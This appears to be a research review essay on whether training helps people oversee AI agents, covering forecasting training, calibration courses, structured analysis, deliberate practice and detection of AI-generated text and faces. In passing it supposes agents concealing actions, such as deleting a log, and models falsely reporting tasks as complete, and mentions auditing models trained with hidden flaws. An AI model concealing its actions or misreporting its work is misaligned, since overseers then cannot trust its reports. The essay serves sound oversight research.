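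The difference between greater sensitivity and greater suspicion matters greatly to an overseer, because most of what they review is harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. An untrained reviewer refuses 5 of the dangerous requests and 5% of the harmless ones (about 50), which gives a sensitivity, *d*′, of about 1.6. After a course, the reviewer refuses 7 of the 10 dangerous requests. If their sensitivity has risen to about 2.2, they still refuse only about 50 harmless requests. If they have only become more suspicious and *d*′ is still 1.6, they refuse about 130.

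Extra suspicion may be worth having when a single command that reviewers miss could destroy a company's data. But an employer can get it without a debiasing course by telling reviewers to refuse whenever they are in doubt. The case for training is that it might help people tell good work from bad.

Bishop and colleagues included two sound arguments to check whether training had simply made students more suspicious of every argument. At the end of the course, trained students rated the flawed argument about a cause 1.92 points lower than untrained students did, and the sound one only 0.27 points lower. So most of the change came from better telling the flawed argument from the sound one. Sixteen months later the gaps were 1.59 and 0.49, which suggests that almost a third of the trained students' extra doubt about the flawed argument was general suspicion. That share is very uncertain because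 there were so few students. The researchers also point out that the extra doubt about sound arguments might be healthy humility rather than a fault.

Much larger studies of this question come from research on misinformation. "Inoculation" teaches people common manipulation techniques, often through a game, so that they will recognise them in the news. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that inoculation games and videos helped participants separate reliable from unreliable news without making them more suspicious overall.

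*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, which combined individual data from 30 experiments with 30,530 people, reached the opposite conclusion. Inoculation and media literacy lessons made people more inclined to call information false, but no better at telling true from false. Making people aware of their biases had no significant effect on either. Paying people for correct answers did improve their ability to tell the two apart, which suggests that some of them could already do better but had not made the effort.

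The choice of news items may explain some of the disagreement. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found that when the true and false items were comparable, two popular inoculation games only made people say "false" more often. Reviewers of AI-written work face a similar situation, because faulty code can look much like sound code.

Feedback may help people learn to tell true information from false. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues report in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* that people got better at this when games designed to help them resist misinformation included exercises with feedback. However, feedback by itself made no significant difference in the analysis of 30 experiments. A course for reviewers should therefore include both sound and faulty work in its exercises, and tell people about their false alarms as well as the faults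 they missed.

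## Do probability training and structured reasoning methods make judgments more accurate?

Feedback is easiest to give when every question eventually gets an undisputed answer, as forecasting questions do. If someone gives an event a 70% chance of happening by June, everyone will know by July whether it happened. Researchers can therefore test forecasting training against real events, over years. Overseers make similar judgments when they estimate how likely an agent's fix is to keep working.

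### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast, averaged over forecasts. Suppose a reviewer gives a software release a 70% chance of crashing within a month. The original version of the score adds up the errors for both outcomes. If the release crashes, the reviewer scores

(0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18,

and if it does not, they score 0.98. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always says 50% scores 0.5, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 2.

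Suppose the reviewer gives each of ten releases a 70% chance of crashing, and seven of them crash. The reviewer is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.42 on average, because they could not tell the seven from the other three. A colleague who said 90% for the seven and 10% for the three would get a better score of 0.02. Forecasters use the term "resolution" for this ability to separate events that happen from events that don't. The Brier score rewards both calibration and resolution, but an overseer who has to pick out the bad releases mainly needs resolution.

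### An hour of training

The largest test of forecasting training took place in a contest that IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. University teams competed to forecast political and economic events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, was led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers and recruited thousands of volunteers. It randomly assigned some volunteers to a short course and others to no training. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports the results.

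The course took an hour or less. Its later versions taught ten principles under the name CHAMPS KNOW. One question in the contest was whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. A trained forecaster would start with a comparison class (C), such as how often Russia had tested missiles in earlier periods of the same length. They would hunt for the right information (H), adjust the forecast as news came in (A) and use mathematical or statistical models where these existed (M). After the date passed, they would do a post-mortem (P) to learn from the result. The course also taught people to select questions they were well placed to answer (S) and, in the last year, to decide how much effort each question deserved. The last four principles dealt with politics: know the powerful players and what they want (K), the norms of institutions (N), other perspectives (O) and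 wildcards such as accidents (W).

Chang and colleagues illustrate the comparison class with the American judgment, before the 2003 invasion, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. About 13% of countries worldwide and 17% of countries in the Middle East had such weapons. Strong evidence could have justified a much higher probability for Iraq, but the researchers found no record of analysts considering what probability to start from.

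| Year | Untrained | Trained | Improvement | Approximate *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10–11% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% | 0.3 |

Trained forecasters had better Brier scores in all four years. The paper's summary puts the improvement at 6 to 11%, but its figure for the second year is 12%. A calibrated forecaster who has the same confidence *p* in every answer has an expected score of 2*p*(1 − *p*), so improving from 0.42 to 0.38 corresponds to going from being right 70% of the time to nearly 75%. That is a good improvement for an hour of training, and it lasted until the end of each nine-month contest.

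The trial had no active control group, so some of the gain could have come from taking any course. In the first year, the project tested two courses, which produced almost identical gains. One taught an early version of CHAMP, and the other, QUEST, taught people to question their views, imagine best and worst cases and challenge their assumptions. Both sets of advice may have been good, or the content may have mattered less than the researchers hoped. Longer hours do not explain the gain, at least in the fourth year, when trained people reported spending 3.7 hours a week on their forecasts and explanations and untrained people reported 4.1.

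In the same year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used. Forecasts that used comparison classes were the most accurate, and the political principles as a group made no difference. But people chose when to use each principle, and past frequencies are probably easiest to find for events that are easy to predict. Forecasts with at least one box ticked also scored slightly worse on average than forecasts with none (0.42 against 0.37, where lower is better), so the ticks are weak evidence about which principles improve accuracy.

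### Did training just make people update more?

The contest scored forecasts for every day a question stayed open. Suppose two people both say 60% for an event that later happens, and halfway through, one of them reads the news and moves to 90%. That person scores 0.17 and the other 0.32 (lower is better), even though their first forecasts were the same. Trained forecasters revised more often, making 1.58 forecasts per question in the first year, compared with 1.35 for the untrained, and 4.27 compared with 1.90 in the third. So the course may have taught people to keep checking the news rather than to judge it better.

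Chang and colleagues found that extra updating explained part of the benefit in the first and third years, but found no significant evidence of this in the other two. Adjusting for the number of updates barely changed the estimated effect of training in any year. In the third year, when the difference in updating was greatest, the estimate fell from 0.10 to 0.08 on their standardised scale. This adjustment is not conclusive, because people who update often may also be keener or better informed. Stronger evidence that training did more than encourage updating is that trained forecasters were already ahead at the beginning of each year, before anyone had had much chance to update.

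A cleaner test would score only each person's first forecast on each question and compare people who answered on the same day, since someone who waits a week has seen a week's more news. If trained people still did better, they must have judged the same information better. If the gap disappeared, the course had mostly taught them to keep updating their forecasts. An auditor who follows a model for months could use either skill, but a reviewer who must approve or refuse a command immediately can make only a first judgment.

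Experience alone did not help much. In the second year, untrained volunteers who had forecast for a year scored 0.39, the same as untrained newcomers.

### Training, teams, selection and averaging

The Good Judgment Project is famous for much larger margins than these. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, its official forecasts consistently beat the simple average of ordinary forecasters by more than 60%. They also beat a prediction market of professional intelligence analysts, who could see classified information, by 25 to 30%. An hour of training cannot explain margins that large, and the project also put people in teams, picked out its best forecasters and combined their answers.

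Selection seems to have mattered most. Each year the project promoted the most accurate 2% of its volunteers and called them superforecasters. About 70% kept that status the next year, whereas nearly all would have lost it if they had only been lucky. Across all forecasters, accuracy in one year had a correlation of 0.65 with accuracy in the next. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. However, the project also grouped superforecasters together, which may explain some of their continuing advantage.

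Teamwork also helped. AI Impacts ranks it above training in a rough list of factors associated with good forecasting, with past performance first and the training module seventh.

The project combined the answers by giving more weight to people with better records and then pushing the average towards 0 or 100%. This second step, called extremising, is used because an average tends to be too cautious when each person knows only part of the evidence. The value of extremising is still disputed, and one expert told AI Impacts that its success in the contest was a fluke. Combining forecasts improved ordinary people's accuracy much more than superforecasters', and in the second year one superforecaster beat the project's formula.

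These contributions overlap, and the percentages have different baselines, so we can't add them up. But they suggest that training slightly raises the accuracy an average person can reach, while the highest accuracy people can reach depends mainly on finding the right people. Finding them took the project thousands of volunteers and a year of questions with known answers. Even superforecasters face a human limit. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy at predicting political events fell towards chance about five years ahead.

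### Practising calibration

Calibration looks like the easiest part of forecasting to teach. People answer questions, say how sure they are, and see how often they were right at each level of confidence. Someone who learns that they are right only 65% of the time when they feel 80% sure can start saying 65%. In a 1980 experiment, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people eleven sessions of 200 questions each, and all the improvement came between the first session and the second.

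Such results have created a market for short commercial courses. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (2024), tested one that takes three to four hours. Trainees answer general-knowledge questions, get feedback and learn two techniques. In the first, they imagine choosing between $1,000 if their answer is right and a spin of a wheel that pays $1,000 with a probability equal to their stated confidence. If they would rather spin the wheel, they are less sure than they said. In the second, they assume their answer is wrong and try to explain why.

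Seventy Canadian intelligence analysts answered questions about city populations before and after the course. For some questions, they gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true figure. Their ranges were much too narrow at first, and this overconfidence fell by a *d* of 1.17 after the course. For the other questions, they judged whether a statement was true and said how sure they were. They were underconfident on these from the start, and the course made them more so, by a *d* of 0.37. Across both tests, they judged about 78% of these statements correctly but were only about 66% sure on average.

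Kelly and Mandel conclude from the two results together that the course mainly taught analysts to be less confident, although the ranges alone would have made it look like a great success. Analysts who improved more on one task did not improve more on the other, which also counts against a general gain in self-knowledge. The study had no untrained group for comparison. Most analysts took the second test within five days, so the study gives little evidence of how long the change lasts.

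The habit of giving wider ranges carried over from general knowledge to city populations, but it was the wrong habit for a different type of question about city populations. Earlier studies that Kelly and Mandel cite also found that calibration does not transfer easily between tasks. Weather forecasters, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players are well calibrated in their own fields, where they quickly learn whether they were right.

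Lowering people's confidence helps only if they were overconfident. Mandel and Barnes analysed more than 2,000 forecasts by intelligence analysts and found them underconfident, so this course might have made those analysts worse. Before paying for a course that shifts everyone's confidence in the same direction, an employer should find out whether its reviewers are overconfident or underconfident in the judgments they make at work.

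### Testing the analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have long relied on another kind of training, which teaches step-by-step methods called structured analytic techniques. After the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons, American law required analysts to use them. One of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer devised at the CIA to counter confirmation bias.

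The analyst draws a table with a column for each possible explanation and a row for each piece of evidence. They rate how well each piece fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), and remove evidence that doesn't help them choose between explanations. Then they add up only the negative ratings for each explanation and prefer the one with the total closest to zero. Finally, they check whether the conclusion depends on a few doubtful items and note what future evidence would change it.

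ACH counts only negative ratings, which can lead people to the wrong conclusion. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an agent deleted a log by accident or to hide something, and rates five pieces of evidence. The ratings for an accident are 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and the ratings for concealment are 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. ACH ignores the four pieces of evidence that strongly suggest an accident and favours concealment, because its total is −1 and the total for an accident is −2.

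These ratings come from *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), which also reports the main controlled test of ACH. The researchers randomly assigned 50 British analysts either to learn and use ACH or to work however they liked. All the analysts judged which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, given the size of each tribe and how common each of 12 characteristics was in it. According to probability theory, the correct answer was the Conda tribe, with a 46% chance.

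The probabilities given by analysts who used ACH were wrong by 26 percentage points on average, and those given by the other analysts were wrong by 21. Random numbers would have been wrong by 33. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 points in favour of ACH to 11 points against it. So the experiment does not establish that ACH does harm, but any benefit on this task is probably very small. ACH also did not help analysts put the four tribes in the right order.

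Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, studied the same analysts' written work to find out what had gone wrong. Only 3 of the 25 who used ACH took account of the size of the tribes, compared with 13 of the 25 who did not. ACH has no step for this, but it was essential here because, judged on the 12 characteristics alone, the man most likely belonged to the Acanda, who make up only 5% of the population. About a third of each group chose the right tribe.

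Many analysts also departed from the method. Only five followed their training by counting just the evidence against each tribe, while 19 counted evidence for and against, which was arguably more sensible. All but one scored the evidence inconsistently.

Research on whether ACH reduces confirmation bias is no more encouraging. Dhami and colleagues describe their own evidence as mixed. They also cite an experiment by Lehner and colleagues on 24 people. ACH reduced the bias in people with no experience of analysis but not in those with experience, partly because the experienced people were less biased to begin with. In a separate test, Martha Whitesmith found no significant reduction.

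An experiment with 50 fairly junior analysts and one puzzle can't settle how ACH performs everywhere. Defenders of the method can also rightly object that real intelligence problems don't come with exact percentages and a complete list of explanations. But Mandel and colleagues see no obvious reason why ACH should work better on harder and vaguer problems. The agencies that require it should have to show that it does.

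Two simple calculations helped far more than the training. The probabilities that analysts gave the four tribes should have added up to 100%, but they averaged 177% with ACH and 154% without. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted each person's figures to add up to 100%, the average error across all 50 analysts fell from 23 points to 15. Averaging everyone's adjusted figures brought it down to 9, with most of that benefit coming from the first three people. The gain from averaging was partly arithmetic, since averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount. But averaging the analysts' answers also improved the ranking of the tribes, while averaging random numbers did not.

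Analysts can also learn to calculate probabilities more accurately, as Mandel found in 2015 when he taught them to work with counts of imagined cases instead of percentages. For example, an agent might make 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. If an alarm goes off for 8 of the dangerous requests and 50 of the harmless ones, the chance that a flagged request is dangerous is 8 in 58, or about 14%. This is much easier to see from the counts than from percentages.

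### Can a method be useful without improving accuracy?

The best defence of structured methods is that they make reasoning visible, which would be useful even if it didn't make anyone more accurate. The US government's handbook describes laying out hypotheses and evidence in a table as the main purpose of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). A supervisor can use the table to see what an auditor considered, and two auditors who disagree can find the row where they differ.

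Some of the results support this defence. All but two of the analysts using ACH identified every piece of relevant evidence, compared with 17 of the 25 others. Fifteen of the ACH group checked how far their conclusion depended on particular items, compared with one of the others. The ACH group also rated the usefulness of each piece of evidence much more accurately, with an average correlation of 0.68 between their ratings and the correct values, compared with 0.17 in the other group. But within the ACH group, analysts who rated the evidence well gave hardly more accurate probabilities than those who rated it badly, whereas in the other group better ratings did go with more accurate probabilities.

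A written record is useful only if it shows how the person really reached their conclusion. Dhami and colleagues classed the final conclusions of 9 of the 25 ACH analysts as inconsistent, but none of the 16 they could classify in the other group. A supervisor who read those nine analysts' tables could wrongly think they had reasoned carefully. It might be better to keep the table as a record of the evidence and drop the rule for adding up the ratings, though that would need its own trial.

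Other structured methods may do better than ACH. QUEST, in effect a short mental checklist, improved forecasts by 11%, although Chang and colleagues say it closely resembled training that intelligence agencies already used. Like "consider the opposite", it prompted people to question their views without telling them how to calculate the answer. The US National Academies point out that people can produce reasons against an explanation they favour if required to.

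Argument mapping, in which people diagram how each claim supports or undermines a conclusion, also has some evidence behind it. Cullen and colleagues reported in 2018 that Princeton students who practised it in a seminar improved more than other students on reasoning questions from the law school admission test. They did not assign students to the seminar at random, and a semester of practice takes far more time than an hour of QUEST.

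### Forecasting against AI

Until 2026, people who were both talented and practised were clearly better forecasters than any AI system. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals finished ahead by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (*p* = 0.935), down from a lead of 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every AI system.

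Both people and AI systems can enter the Metaculus Cup. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that an AI system was leading on 20 August. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. The contest ended in September with AI systems in the top two places, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026), and it was the first time an AI system had won.

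A third comparison is more open to dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, largely alone, and updated them little. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute also acknowledges that its human baseline is old and that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. The Metaculus results avoid this problem because people and machines forecast the same events in the same season.

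An hour of training would still make most people better forecasters, but it would not put them ahead of AI again. People can tell which AI systems forecast well, even when those systems forecast better than they do, by waiting and scoring the predictions against events. A reviewer deciding whether to approve a command can't wait to see what happens, and may never learn whether the last approval was a mistake.

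## When does deliberate practice produce expertise, and does overseeing AI meet the conditions?

After a year, untrained volunteers in the Good Judgment Project forecast no better than newcomers, even though they had learned how their questions turned out. Many people also do a job for years without getting better at it. The psychologist Anders Ericsson tried to explain why some practice produces great skill and most experience does not.

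### Practice and experience

*The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Romer, 1993) defines deliberate practice as activities specially designed to improve a person's performance. The person works on a particular weakness, finds out immediately how each attempt went, and tries again. Ideally a teacher diagnoses the errors and chooses the exercises. This kind of practice takes so much effort that people can keep it up for only a limited time each day.

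Ordinary work offers little deliberate practice. In a three-hour baseball game, a batter may face 5 to 15 pitches, of which one or two test a particular weakness. In three hours with a dedicated pitcher, the same batter can have several hundred attempts. Mistakes also matter more at work than in practice, so people stick to methods they already trust. Ericsson and colleagues describe typesetters who were still working far below their ability after about ten years on the job. They improved by 58 to 97% over 20 weeks when their employer offered a bonus for better work.

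A reviewer who approves an agent's requests all day is simply doing the job, like the batter during a game. *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (Ericsson and Harwell, 2019) calls this "naïve practice". It also describes a study in which older expert pianists had practised alone for an average of 57,739 hours and younger ones for 17,927. The older pianists played no better, because much of their later practice had only maintained their existing skill.

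### How much does practice explain?

The best-known evidence in the 1993 paper came from 30 violin students in Berlin, grouped by ability. Students in the better groups said they had practised alone for more hours by the age of 18. Ericsson and colleagues concluded that differences in practice largely account for differences in skill, even among experts. Malcolm Gladwell later turned this into a rule in his book *Outliers* that expertise takes 10,000 hours, which Ericsson rejected.

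A meta-analysis led by the psychologist Brooke Macnamara, *Deliberate practice and performance in music, games, sports, education, and professions* (2014), found a weaker relationship. Practice explained 26% of the variance in performance in games, 21% in music, 18% in sports, 4% in education and less than 1% in professions.

The last figure sounds like terrible news for anyone hoping to train overseers, but a share of variance describes differences between people. It does not show how much one person gains. If practice has a steady effect, and the people who practise more do not differ in other ways, then

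share of variance = (*b* × SD of hours ÷ SD of scores)²,

where *b* is the gain from each hour and SD is the standard deviation. Suppose that every 100 hours of practice helps a reviewer find four more faults on the imaginary test with 40 planted faults, where scores have a standard deviation of 8. If reviewers' hours of practice have a standard deviation of 100, practice explains (4/8)², or 25% of the variance. If nearly everyone has practised for about the same time, with a standard deviation of 20 hours, it explains (0.8/8)², or 1%. Each reviewer gains just as much from an hour of practice in both cases.

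A high share can also mislead, since talented people may practise more because they enjoy doing well. A share near zero is still what we would see if practice at work had no effect, so the figure for professions is weak evidence either way about what a well-designed course could do.

*The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* (Macnamara and Maitra, 2019) repeated the violin study with 39 students in Cleveland. This time the interviewers did not know which group each student belonged to, and the students did not know the study's purpose.

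| Group | Hours of practice alone by age 18, Berlin | Hours of practice alone by age 18, Cleveland |
|---|---|---|
| Best violinists | 7,410 | 8,224 |
| Good violinists | 5,301 | 9,844 |
| Less accomplished violinists | 3,420 | 4,558 |

In the replication, the good violinists had again practised much more than the less accomplished ones, but the best had not practised more than the good. Group differences accounted for 26% of the variance in hours, compared with 48% in the original study. With 13 students in each group, the replication can't show that the best violinists practise less than the good ones, but it does undermine the claim that hours of practice separate the two groups.

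Ericsson and Harwell replied that the 2014 meta-analysis had counted many activities that were not deliberate practice, such as attending nursing lectures and watching one's own sport on television. When they kept only studies that met stricter criteria, practice explained 29% of the variance. They then corrected for measurement error, since people remember their past practice poorly, and the share rose to 61%. The standard correction is

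corrected share = observed share ÷ (reliability of practice estimates × reliability of performance measures).

Ericsson and Harwell put the reliability of the practice estimates at 0.6. Raising 29% to 61% also requires the performance measures to have a reliability of about 0.8. The result depends heavily on these assumptions, and the correction also assumes that people's memory errors are random. If successful musicians tend to exaggerate how much they practised, 61% is too high. Ericsson was also defending his own theory. By his account, very few of the studies met all the criteria for deliberate practice. Most of those he kept involved people practising alone, with a clear goal but without a teacher's regular guidance.

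Both sides agree that practice improves the person who does it, which Macnamara and Maitra call "indisputable". An employer who wants better reviewers mainly needs that to be true. The two sides disagree about why some people end up better than others, and the highest level a reviewer can reach depends on the answer. The results for violinists suggest that a laboratory could not turn every good auditor into one of the best by adding hours of practice.

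### What a person needs in order to learn

Violinists can hear their own wrong notes, but many professionals get no comparable feedback, and some of them become confident without becoming accurate. Kahneman and Klein (2009) tried to explain this difference in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Daniel Kahneman was known for documenting errors of judgment, and Gary Klein for studying firefighters who made good decisions in seconds. They expected to disagree about experts' intuitions but mostly agreed.

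Both accept that skilled intuition is recognition. A cue in the situation reminds the expert of something they have learned, though they often cannot name the cue. For example, some nurses in intensive care could tell that a newborn was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first they could not explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the signs, including some that the medical literature had not yet described. They then used those signs to teach new nurses.

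Intuition of this kind requires an environment regular enough to contain valid cues, and a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Infections and burning buildings give early signs, but share prices offer almost none, because any public sign of a rise would already have raised the price. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions emerges only under particular conditions.

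People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his predictions come true.

Professionals often meet the conditions in one part of their job but not in another. Financial auditors can be expert at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. They probably won't notice the difference, because confidence depends more on how coherent a story is than on how good the evidence is. Similarly, someone who audits AI could be excellent at finding coding errors but bad at noticing when a model is concealing something, and be equally confident in both judgments.

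### Lie detection, the hard case

People judge poorly when valid cues are scarce, as they are in lie detection. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled studies of more than 24,000 people and found that they correctly told lies from truths 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Most of the behaviour people associate with lying, such as looking away, has little to do with it. Police officers and judges also seldom find out for certain whether someone lied to them, so years of experience don't necessarily make them better at detecting lies.

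Training makes people slightly better at telling lies from truths. Hauch and colleagues (2016), in *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?*, pooled 30 studies and found that training raised accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations. On a test with 16 statements, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, so an effect of that size would raise accuracy from 54% to roughly 58%. People got better at identifying lies (0.42) and no worse at identifying truths (0.06), which suggests they had not simply become more suspicious.

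Training that taught people to examine the content of what someone said had larger effects, while feedback alone and lessons on body language did little. This fits Kahneman and Klein's first condition, because feedback can't teach people to use cues that barely exist. For an overseer who suspects an AI system of deception, checking its claims against other evidence seems better than looking for a suspicious manner.

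### Recognising AI-generated text

Without training, people are almost as bad at recognising AI-written text as they are at recognising lies. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants were 50 to 52% accurate. It also cites earlier training that raised accuracy only to about 55%. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), people rated AI-written and human-written news almost identically (*d* = 0.04).

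Some people are far better than others at recognizing AI-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid annotators to judge whether articles were written by AI, as half of them were. Four annotators who never used language models, or did not use them for writing, flagged 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones, and were confident in their answers. Five who often used language models for writing flagged 93% of the AI articles and about 4% of the human ones. The majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

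Nobody had trained them, and nobody told them during the study whether they were right. But they may have had excellent feedback before it, because someone who uses a chatbot to draft and edit text sees a huge number of examples and knows which words came from the machine. They also had valid cues to learn, such as overused words, formulaic sentences and quotations in which every expert talks the same way.

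Nine people are too few to show that using chatbots produces this skill. Russell and colleagues found one outstanding annotator among their first five, then looked for others with a similar background. All four recruits also did well, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But people who write and edit for a living may already have been sensitive to style.

A randomised experiment gives better evidence that people can learn. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of short passages and asked which passage in each pair a person had written. Half the participants saw the correct answer after every pair. They got 65% right, compared with 55% for those who saw their results only at the end. Their odds of answering correctly rose by about 5% with each pair, while the other group did not improve.

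The comparison is unusually fair because both groups did the same task. Feedback also improved calibration. When people without feedback gave the highest confidence rating, they were right less than half the time, apparently because they held firm but mistaken ideas about how AI writes. How often people used AI did not predict their accuracy in either group, which is hard to reconcile with Russell's result unless only use for writing predicts accuracy.

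Milička and colleagues did not retest participants later, and they used passages from a single model, so the gain may be specific to that model. One of Russell's experts caught 87% of the articles by OpenAI's GPT-4o but only 17% of those by the newer o1-Pro, and none when the researchers instructed o1-Pro to avoid the usual signs of AI writing. This expert had treated contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-Pro used both. The other four experts' detection rates hardly fell, partly because they relied on different cues, so a group of reviewers who look for different cues may cope better with a new model than any one of them.

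### Recognising AI-generated faces

A few minutes of training can make a difference in how people judge faces, though sometimes a less useful one than the headline result suggests. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) showed people examples of flaws in computer-generated faces, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, then had them practise on ten faces with feedback. The training took about five minutes.

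| Group | Fake faces detected, untrained | Fake faces detected, trained | *d*′, untrained | *d*′, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical people | 31% | 51% | −0.49 | −0.07 |
| Super-recognisers | 41% | 64% | 0.02 | 0.74 |

Super-recognisers are exceptionally good at recognising faces. A sensitivity (*d*′) of zero is no better than guessing, and a negative value means people called real faces fake more often than they called fake ones fake. Training therefore took typical people from systematically wrong to no better than guessing. Only trained super-recognisers could really tell real faces from fake ones.

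The researchers recruited the trained and untrained groups separately instead of assigning people at random. Trained people also took nearly twice as long over each face, so some of the improvement may have come from looking more carefully. Choosing the right people made more difference than training them, as it did in forecasting. After the lesson, super-recognisers were ahead of typical people by 0.80, while the lesson had improved typical people by 0.42. The University of Reading's *Five minutes of training could help you spot fake AI faces* adds that the researchers have yet to test whether the effect lasts, and that people did worse than in earlier studies of older software.

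Gray's faces came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older kind of image generator. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) warns that the signs that exposed GAN faces may not work for newer systems. Training can still help with newer images if it teaches newer signs. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) found that a short course helped analysts tell photographs from the output of current diffusion models, which build an image out of noise. The analysts also wrongly rejected fewer real photographs, so they had not simply become more suspicious. In October, *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) noted that it was still unclear how training effects vary between generators. Nobody seems to have followed the same trained people through several generations of image models to see how quickly their skill goes out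 of date.

All these studies test whether people can tell where something came from. Overseers usually know that already and need to judge whether the work is good. The studies show that people can quickly learn subtle cues in AI output when someone gives them the answers, but not that the differences between sound and faulty AI work are as easy to learn.

### Does oversight meet the conditions?

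Parts of overseeing AI meet the conditions. A programmer who accepts code that crashes will find out within minutes, and a command that deletes files does so whichever model wrote it. A reviewer can learn these cues and use them for years. A particular model's habits, such as reporting success when half the task is missing, are also learnable, but the next version may have different ones. Training should therefore concentrate on what makes an action dangerous or a piece of work wrong. Knowledge of each model's habits should be renewed every few months.

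Other parts of overseeing AI fail the second condition because people find out late, or never, whether their judgment was right. Code that leaks a password can run for years without anyone noticing. Someone who compares two answers to a difficult research question may never learn which was right. If the only check is whether other raters agree, all the raters may be making the same mistake.

The feedback can even be misleading, as the typhoid doctor's was. If raters prefer confident answers, a model trained on their ratings will give more of them, and the raters will see more answers they consider good. Their experience would seem to confirm their judgment even if the accuracy of the answers had not changed.

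Rare cases are a separate problem because they give people little practice. Kahneman and Klein use the example of bank loans, where so few borrowers default that loan officers find it hard to learn who will. Kahneman and Klein recommend leaving the job to a formula. Suppose a reviewer handles 200 requests a day for 220 days a year, and one request in 10,000 is dangerous. The reviewer would see four or five dangerous requests a year, and would need almost four years to see 17, the number of pairs that Milička's participants judged in one sitting. The reviewer also might not find out about the dangerous requests they approved.

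### Supplying the missing feedback

An employer can plant test cases, as Anthropic did in its experiment with the swapped command. To turn that experiment into practice, a company would tell people straight away whether they had caught the command and what should have given it away. If one request in 200 were a harmless imitation of a dangerous one, the reviewer above would get about 220 imitations a year, or one every working day. For deliberate practice, the company could also set aside an hour a week for cases chosen to match each reviewer's past mistakes. Those cases would need to include difficult but sound requests as well.

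About 98% of the dangerous requests that this reviewer met would be planted, so the reviewer would mostly learn what planted cases look like. If those cases always used the same few tricks, scores could rise while real dangers still got through. To check for this, an employer could base some cases on real incidents, keep them out of the training, and see whether reviewers improved on those too.

Outcome data avoid this weakness because the faults are real. A company could record each verdict with the reviewer's confidence and reasons, then tell the reviewer when code failed or someone had to undo a change. But it would see outcomes only for the work it approved, just as a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. It could fill this gap by running a random sample of refused commands in an isolated copy of the system. Outcomes can also be slow to arrive. If a fault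 takes six months to appear and the model changes every four months, the reviewer will be learning about a model they no longer oversee. To give feedback sooner, the company could have specialists re-examine a random sample of approved work within a day or two.

Both methods need someone who knows the right answer. A laboratory can partly meet this need by training a model to have a hidden flaw and asking auditors to find it, since the people who built in the flaw know what it is. This would give auditors practice at a task for which they otherwise get almost no feedback. However much they practised, though, they still would not learn whether flaws that arise by accident resemble the ones people think to build in.

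## Can training keep people alert to a system that is nearly always right?

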